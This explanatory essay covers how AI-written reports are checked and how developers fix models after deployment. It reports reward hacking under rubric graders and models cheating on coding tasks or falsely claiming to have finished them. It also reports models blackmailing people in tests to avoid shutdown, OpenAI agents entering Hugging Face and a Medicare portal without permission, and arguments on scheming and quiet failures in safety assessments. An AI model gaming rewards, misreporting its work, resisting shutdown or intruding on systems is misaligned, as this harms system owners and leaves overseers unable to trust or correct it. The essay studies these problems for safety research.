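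The new interface only rearranged information that the agent had already recorded. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Reviewers could find the agent's claims faster but had no new reason to doubt them.

A similar interface might halve the time the manager spends on the salon report. But if the figure of 40,000 includes salons that have closed, she would reach the wrong figure faster, and her mistake would be no more likely to come out later. Making such failures louder requires information from a source other than the AI's own account and the reviewer's impression of it.

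### Looking up the facts one at a time

Factual statements are the easiest part of the report to check against outside evidence. A checker, usually a language model, splits the text into short claims that make sense on their own. It then searches for evidence on each one and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The text's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

Models are good at splitting text into individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted. They found that one claim misrepresented the original answer and that the model had left out three others.

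The score is less reliable because it depends on how finely the model splits the text, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. A report with three true claims and one false one scores 75%. If the model divides each true claim into three, the same report scores 90%. Coarse splitting can also mislead, because checkers tend to pass a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of those parts, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

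Readers can catch some errors just by opening the cited source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that the cited sources did not confirm 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial research. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the date as 3 November.

A careless check can miss other errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in its hand-labelled samples, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searches the files for these numbers will find them. In the salon report, €50 could be the competitor's price for one hairdresser rather than for a whole salon.

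*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system similar to the salon case, which assesses start-ups for a British investment fund. Two reviewers checked each of 240 cited claims in 20 reports against its source, and found full support for 84.2% of the claims and at least partial support for 93.3%. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting, and the reviewers listed nine important issues that the reports had not mentioned. Checking claims one by one cannot expose an omission, because there is no claim to check. The salon report may contain only true sentences even if it leaves out that most salons have signed three-year contracts with the competitor.

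Experts also often misjudge harder claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check AI research reports on questions from their own fields. Among the claims, they hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

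Automatic checkers that compare a claim with short search excerpts did no better on the full set of claims, getting at most 58.5% right. A more thorough program, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions, got 83.4% right at about $1.16 per claim. That is cheap for one important fact, but checking a report with hundreds of claims would cost hundreds of dollars.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

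Much of what makes a report good is not a fact that anyone can look up. Developers who want to train models on such work often use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A grader, normally another model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here is an invented rubric for market-entry reports, applied to two of them:

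| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the main obstacle to entry | 4 | Yes | No |
| Estimates the size of the market | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Names three competitors | 2 | No | Yes |
| Lists several risks | 2 | No | Yes |
| Describes ways to advertise | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Report B scores higher even though it misses the three-year contracts, which could make the whole plan fail. It makes up the lost points with material that is easy to produce.

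Good model graders agree with people reasonably well on single criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models as its reference. These models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders in medicine and science, about as high as human graders score against each other on comparable tests. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed with it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

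A model in training can exploit a weak grader's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the unanimous rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. In many of the rejected cases, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

Better grading does not make up for what a rubric leaves out. On 85.8% of prompts, judges who used the rubric preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger grader. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

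Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a report should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and they trained each model once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks more closely at how easy points make up for hard ones. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

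The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria, counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, and added conditions that could void a group. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. But in writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model, so rubric training does not always make a model worse.

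Other groups have found similar patterns. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell while the rubric reward kept climbing. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), parts of the score fell as the total rose. Proposed remedies include leaving out random criteria during training and repairing faulty rubrics before training starts (*RubricArmor*, 2026).

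Developers can also combine a rubric with a check of the facts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a research agent with this reward:

R = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × rubric score × share of citations that hold up

Multiplying the citation term by the rubric score stops the agent from earning points for well-sourced reports that fail the task. But a report with a perfect rubric score and no valid citations still earns 0.75. When a model assigned each report's rubric score separately, about half got nearly full marks, so Xie and colleagues had the grader compare each report with a reference report.

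A rubric breaks one large judgment into many small ones, but each of these is still a judgment. A gap in the rubric doesn't show up in the score. Researchers noticed the declines in these experiments because they had kept a second measure out of training.

### Forecasts that come due

Readers can't check the salon report's prediction today, but they can check it later if it is precise enough. "The market looks promising" can never turn out to be wrong. A testable forecast needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. An example is "There is a 70% chance that, on 31 December next year, the company's accounts will show at least 2,000 salons in the new country that have paid for three months in a row." Requiring three months of payment prevents a later argument about whether free trials count.

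The Brier score measures how good a set of such forecasts was:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the AI made three forecasts about the new market:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
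|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 paying salons by the end of next year | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| The competitor still charges €50 in June | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| At least half of trial users become customers | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |

The Brier score is 0.69 / 3 = 0.23, slightly better than saying 50% every time.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. With a true belief of 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25. It would take about 84 such forecasts, on independent questions, for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. One market-entry report might supply ten forecasts, and they might not be independent, because a single recession could worsen most of their scores at once.

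The investment fund's records show how long the wait can be. Tang and Carson compared their system's scores with the fate of 243 past investments. None of the 73 investments from the last two years had yet failed completely, so they relied on 142 that were at least three years old. If someone picks one total loss and one other investment at random from these, the system gave the total loss the lower score 71% of the time. The size of the fund's first payment, a rough sign of its own confidence, did this 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. (The system produces scores out of 100 and not probabilities, so the Brier score does not apply.)

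However, the system scored these companies after their outcomes were largely known. It searched the present-day web, and its model had a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. It found outside evidence for 64% of the factual categories for companies that more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for total losses. The difference could reflect early promise, or news coverage that came with later success. Recording forecasts before the outcomes are known avoids this problem.

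A dated forecast can raise the surfacing rate, but only if the company enters the market. Otherwise there is no outcome to check, just as Tang and Carson have none for the start-ups that the fund turned down. Staff could also reach the forecast 2,000 customers by selling at a loss. Even a correct forecast would not show whether the money would have earned more at home.

### Trials and what they cost

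Comparing entry with staying at home requires evidence about both options. The company can't repeatedly test both on the same country, but it can randomise smaller decisions. For example, it could draw lots to assign some towns the AI's recommended sales strategy and others its usual one. If results in the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the strategy is probably responsible.

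Suppose sales vary between towns by about 20% for unrelated reasons, and the company wants to detect a difference of 10%. With the same conventional demands as in the earlier calculation for business advice, it needs:

n = 2 × 7.84 × (0.20 / 0.10)² ≈ 63 towns in each group

A small country may not have 126 suitable towns, and the trial would need months of sales data from each. The trial of AI business advice in Kenya needed 640 firms. By the time such a trial ends, the company may already have had to decide, and the model that gave the advice may be obsolete.

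Quick outcomes are much cheaper to test. Tang and Carson had two analysts assess the same 20 applications for investment, one by hand and the other with the AI system, and the analysts swapped methods halfway through. The system cut the average working time per application from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes, and the analysts spent about half of the remaining time checking and correcting its reports. Tang and Carson describe this as a small timing comparison, not a controlled trial. They did not compare the quality of the analysts' conclusions, and nobody will know for years which applicants deserved the money. Quick tests like this one mainly measure speed, so an employer who pays for no other kind will learn little about judgment.

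### Critics and debates

AI critics can help much sooner, while the manager is still deciding. She may not know about the three-year contracts, but if a critic points them out, she might see at once why they matter.

The specialists who judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly on their own did much better with this sort of help. In later rounds, an AI agent challenged the verdicts it disagreed with and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. As Huang and colleagues brought in stronger agents, accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts:

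| Specialist at first | Agent | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists adopted most of the agent's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. But when a specialist and the agent were both wrong, the specialist never found the right answer. Huang and colleagues also had AI agents judge each other's cases and concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than skill in weighing it did. The study had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the improvement may come from a second look. The claims also had known answers, unlike the salon report's prediction.

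Critics seem to add less when they have no new evidence. Tang and Carson's system includes a "sceptic", a second run of the same model that looks for contradictions and can only lower a score. Adding the sceptic raised the rank correlation between scores and investment results from 0.38 to 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They don't know whether the criticism produced this gain or any second opinion would have done as well. Xie and colleagues tried to improve their research agent by training it to predict the flaws in given answers without looking anything up. This training barely helped, and they suspect that the model could find only superficial errors this way.

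In a debate, two models defend opposing answers in front of a judge who doesn't know which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. One model might argue for entering the new market and the other against. The second claims that three-year contracts tie most salons to the competitor, the first denies it, and the second produces the competitor's standard contract. The manager judging the debate can read the relevant clause, though she couldn't have surveyed the whole market herself.

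A dispute about whether the competitor will start a price war doesn't shrink this way, because neither model can produce a document that settles it. If neither model has information about the contracts, they won't come up in the debate, and the manager may come away more confident because she has heard both sides.

### Whether to want the market at all

Even if the facts hold up, 2,000 salons sign up, and a trial favours the AI's strategy, entering the market could still have been a mistake. The founders may have wanted a small company they enjoyed running and ended up with a large one and an exhausted staff.

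The report could make part of this checkable by forecasting that no more than two of the 15 employees will leave within a year. If six leave, the report was wrong about the strain. But as with the care home decision, two founders who agree on every figure can still disagree about how much strain the growth was worth. A critic can remind them of something they care about and had overlooked, but each founder still has to decide how much it matters.

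People also revise their goals after they see the results, as several participants did in the first study of the computer-using agent. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. That is reasonable for recipes, but a manager whose company has signed up 900 salons instead of 2,000 can likewise say that the real aim was to learn about the market. If she wrote down her aim before approving the report, her colleagues can at least see that it has changed and ask her why.

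## What does the difference mean for fixing AI systems as they are deployed?

AI developers discover many of a model's faults only after people start using it, then correct the model and release it again. When OpenAI rolled out a flattering version of GPT-4o, it saw the problem within days and restored the older version.

### What learning from deployment requires

People have improved most complicated technology, including cars and operating systems, by fixing faults after release. Millions of users try things that no test team would think of, so they find faults that the developer could not have predicted. A developer who waited to release a model until nobody could find a fault in it would never release it, and would never learn from its users.

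Fixing AI systems as they are deployed works only if somebody sees the failure, the developer can trace it to a cause it can change, and the failure leaves people able to use what they learned.

Faults are harder to trace in a model than in an ordinary program. A programmer can repeatedly halve the list of recent changes until she finds the faulty one, but a model's behaviour results from its whole training, and retraining it to test each possible cause is expensive. OpenAI came to believe that several changes had together made GPT-4o flatter people, although each had looked beneficial alone. Developers do sometimes find the cause. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After the company removed it, the model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

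Fixing a failure after deployment depends on somebody seeing it, and quiet failures usually go unseen. Suppose a new model has 100 loud faults and 100 quiet ones. Each release exposes 80% of the remaining loud faults and 2% of the remaining quiet ones. The developer fixes every fault it sees without creating new ones.

| Release | Loud faults exposed | Quiet faults exposed | Total exposed | Faults left |
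|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 118 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 95 |

By the third release, the model still has nearly half of its original faults, and almost all of those are quiet. A manager who follows complaints would think it was almost free of faults, because the number of exposed faults has fallen by 94% since the first release. At the rate quiet faults are being removed, the developer would need about 34 releases to remove half of them.

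### Early warnings about invisible problems

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that gets steadily better at reaching goals it can measure and worse at reaching the ones it cares about. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and measure which ones work, but she can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because she has nothing to measure. Similarly, a police force that tries to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

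Christiano expected people to notice such problems and repair their measures for a while. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to follow, and a whole society might fail quietly, with no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) applies this concern to the ordinary engineering cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers make their code fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble, and the company stops fixing problems because it no longer sees them.

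Wentworth considers RLHF the same kind of scheme, since it rewards a model when a human sees nothing wrong. He grants that it fixes some problems, but calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because he thinks it makes the rest much harder to see. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives him some support, since training made models' mistakes harder for people to spot. But "uniquely" seems too strong, because agents that learn from automatic tests also end up with errors that those tests miss. Any check will have this effect if developers train a model to pass it.

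Some problems stay hidden even though nobody has a reason to hide them. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly harmed people. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal the damage. He also imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, but its owner never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and watching it produce electricity gives them no reason to.

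One objection is that large organisations hide problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that disasters usually expose such problems eventually, and that twentieth-century technology was rarely powerful enough for a disaster to kill everyone. His argument therefore depends on how much damage a hidden problem can do before it surfaces. Society can probably tolerate being slow to notice that a chatbot gives mediocre business advice.

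### Two intrusions in the summer of 2026

Even when agents act in computer systems, the time it takes to discover their actions can vary widely, as two incidents from 2026 show. In both, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the break-in was discovered earlier that week. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026).

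The other intrusion happened earlier but took much longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents a minister released to the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency read it the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

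The Hugging Face intrusion surfaced within 30 days, but the Medicare one did not. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare intrusion for 12 weeks, until the company responsible reported it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or opened patients' records. A system's owner has little reason to look for an intruder that does no obvious damage.

The Hugging Face incident, a loud failure, helped expose a quiet one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it found the Medicare access while reviewing older training and test runs after the incident. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs. Developers who keep records can search them for more cases once they know from a loud failure what to look for.

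Such a search is easiest when the target is well defined, as unauthorised access is. If a developer learned that its model had been giving subtly bad career advice, it might have every conversation on file, but someone would still have to judge the advice in each one. These two cases also can't show how often such intrusions stay hidden, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong without a scheming AI

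Bowkis and colleagues fear that quiet failures could undermine the research meant to make AI safe. They consider a developer who hands more and more alignment research to AI agents. Their argument has several steps:

1. Because nobody can safely test a powerful model where it could do serious harm, researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. This is a fuzzy task that people do badly.
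2. Agents that learn from these judgments pick up their flaws, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
3. Reviewers approve work containing these mistakes, and other research builds on it. If agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure spreads to every project that uses it.
4. People or agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment and treat the evidence as more independent than it is.
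5. The assessment shows a low risk, so the developer deploys the model.

These steps can all happen without an AI trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this outcome with one in which people and agents fail to find a way to align the next model. In that case, the developer at least knows it has failed and can decide not to deploy the model.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`. A model that sees the file name can tell it is being tested, which makes the result worthless. The mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

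The fourth step can go wrong even if every piece of research is sound. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It then receives *n* papers, all reassuring. A harmless model would always produce a reassuring result, and a scheming one would do so half the time. The probability that the model is scheming is now:

P = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

Here q is the probability that a scheming model would produce all *n* reassuring results. If the papers are independent, q = 0.5ⁿ. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a scheming model would pass every test when that assumption is wrong, then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ.

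| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

A developer who overlooks the assumption that ten papers share underestimates the risk about a hundredfold, and another 90 papers of the same kind barely help. These figures are invented, but the example of ten papers with a shared assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues. A developer could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but the evidence would then depend on the agent's judgment.

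One way to train agents for tasks that are hard to judge is to train them on similar tasks that people judge well and hope that the skill carries over. But checking whether it has carried over requires someone to judge the hard task. Another way is to split a hard judgment into easier ones, as in a debate between models. Some of the pieces will still be matters of judgment, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

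The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and its evidence from current models supports only part of that argument. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Because these cases were caught, they show that models misreport their work, but not that the misreports get past careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

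### Feedback that is too dangerous to wait for

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note he first wrote for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research may not recover from long periods of error as other sciences have, because its most informative test may be too dangerous to run. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but some of them may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but less informative. Every field faces this tradeoff between direct and safe feedback, but some have better options than others.

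Research on making AI more capable gets fairly good feedback. The quality of a document about company culture is hard to judge, but its effects should eventually show up in profits, and an idea for improving a model eventually shows up in test scores. A company may waste money finding out, but the test isn't catastrophic. In alignment research, the fully direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the result. The safest test is to ask people whether the research looks good, which may reward the wrong thing. Griffin therefore thinks alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable. He considers it an open question whether researchers can find tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

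Carlsmith's essay suggests where to look for them. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a clear measure improved | Making a model cheat less often |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a weak model's supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
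| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding which overall safety strategy to follow |

The categories depend on which checks are available, not on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He trusts people to evaluate normal science much more than he trusts them to evaluate conceptual research, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

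Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because much alignment research is normal science, and in some ways easier than biology. Researchers can inspect a model's internals, and many experiments take only as long as the computation. He expects automated researchers to do this work first and then use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, identify people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help enable those people to catch them. Such experiments would measure the miss rate on tasks that normally have no answer key, but only for mistakes that somebody had thought to plant.

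He also explains why bad evaluation does more harm in safety work. If flattery or reward hacking ruins a training run, the developer loses time and money and tries again, but there may be no second attempt if it ruins a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. So even on his more hopeful view, the developer eventually has to make the judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

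### The case for optimism

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* begins with problems that developers have already fixed. In early 2025, the latest models worried him enough that he wrote a warning memo inside Anthropic. Some models manipulated tests, some lied, and most were willing in test scenarios to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. By his account, the memo's warnings did not hold up. On Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) behaved much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period. Simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar harmful behaviour to essentially zero, where it has remained.

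This is strong evidence that developers can correct faults once they can see them. But the evidence depends on audits, and a model that had learned to recognise audits would also score better. Anthropic used information from inside its models to estimate this effect, and Leike thinks it explains little of the improvement, although he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

He also thinks that developers need to solve a much smaller problem than aligning a superintelligence. They need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do that research more than they trust themselves. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could that model. Its work would be in their own field and at their own level, so they could understand it.

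Much of the work also has a score. One example is performance gap recovered, a measure of how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor:

PGR = (result with weak supervision − supervisor's own result) / (strong model's best result − supervisor's own result)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the supervisor's, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. An agent can try hundreds of training methods and keep those that raise the score. Leike lists other areas that have their own measures, including automated audits for models already in use. For areas without such measures, he suggests that researchers could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to exploit.

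That leaves research taste, such as a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike estimates that such decisions take up only a very small share of his field's working time. Models with poor taste could try many ideas, discard most of the results, and replicate the interesting ones several times. Even if agents never acquire taste, researchers who no longer had to do engineering would get far more done. This last point is hard to dispute, because people would still make the difficult judgments.

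Leike acknowledges the lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks and says that developers are still working "on easy mode", since they can read what today's models produce. Researchers can also calculate the PGR only for questions with known correct answers. It is hard to judge whether a training method that scores well on those questions also works on questions without an answer key.

### Judgment inside ordinary work

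Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued in a comment below Leike's essay that nobody can separate taste from the rest of the work. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Each decision is small, and a reviewer would have to go through the entire project to check them all.

If Pfau is right, the share of working time spent on judgment is a poor guide to how much of the result depends on it. Choosing between two ways of scoring an experiment may take five minutes and determine the result of a month's work. Suppose a project involves 40 such choices, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the choices are independent, the agent gets all 40 right in only about 45% of projects. Many wrong choices would do no harm, but a reader of the final report couldn't easily tell which ones did.

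Pfau also doubts that AI research would correct itself as human science does. Rival research groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, so a field can be reliable even if individual groups aren't. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the work, they may all make the same mistake. Repeating an experiment ten times with copies of one model will expose a chance error in the first run, but if the model habitually picks a misleading way of scoring, all ten runs will give the same misleading result.

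He also expects such errors to become more common. Models have learned to explain their work partly from people who wrote clear explanations alongside their proofs and code. When models go beyond what people can do, they will have fewer of these examples and depend more on human preferences, which are a weaker guide.

Developers can partly address this by having another company's model repeat the work, or by instructing an agent to rerun its analysis under every reasonable scoring rule. If the conclusion holds under all of them, the choice of rule didn't matter. Rerunning the analysis replaces a judgment with a measurement, but only where somebody has recognised that there was a choice to make. Human scientists also share assumptions, sometimes for decades, as physicists did about the aether. Pfau's objection therefore matters only if AI models share more of their errors than human research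 groups do. That is plausible, but neither he nor Leike offers a measurement.

### Which premises carry the disagreement

Leike and his critics agree that a developer can fix many faults it can see. None of them claims that anyone can reliably train models on hard fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the agents aren't scheming.

They differ more over what a decision to deploy would rest on. If one clear experiment could show whether a model was scheming, there would be little evidence to combine, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty shrinks when fewer pieces of evidence are needed. If someone must weigh hundreds of related results, the hard judgment comes at the end, even if it takes little time. In his essay, Leike explains how to measure progress in many areas of research but says little about how to combine the results into a single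 verdict, which seems to be the largest gap in his case.

Researchers also disagree about whether weaker models give adequate warning of what stronger ones will do. Leike expects a continuous transition, in which developers adjust their safeguards with each small improvement and see many failures while the damage is still limited. Bowkis and colleagues reply that today's misaligned behaviour is often easy to catch because models state their intentions or deceive people clumsily, and that methods tested on such models may stop working on models beyond human level. The improvements of 2025 can't settle this, because they show that developers corrected the faults their audits revealed but provide much less evidence about faults the audits missed.

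*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, discusses whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and improve it step by step until it fully accepts correction. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

The difference affects how much a developer can infer from a period without complaints. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious fault. If such a fault would have an 80% chance of becoming visible within three months, three months without complaints should lower the developer's estimate to about 5%. If the fault would have only a 2% chance of becoming visible in that time, the estimate should fall only to 19.7%.
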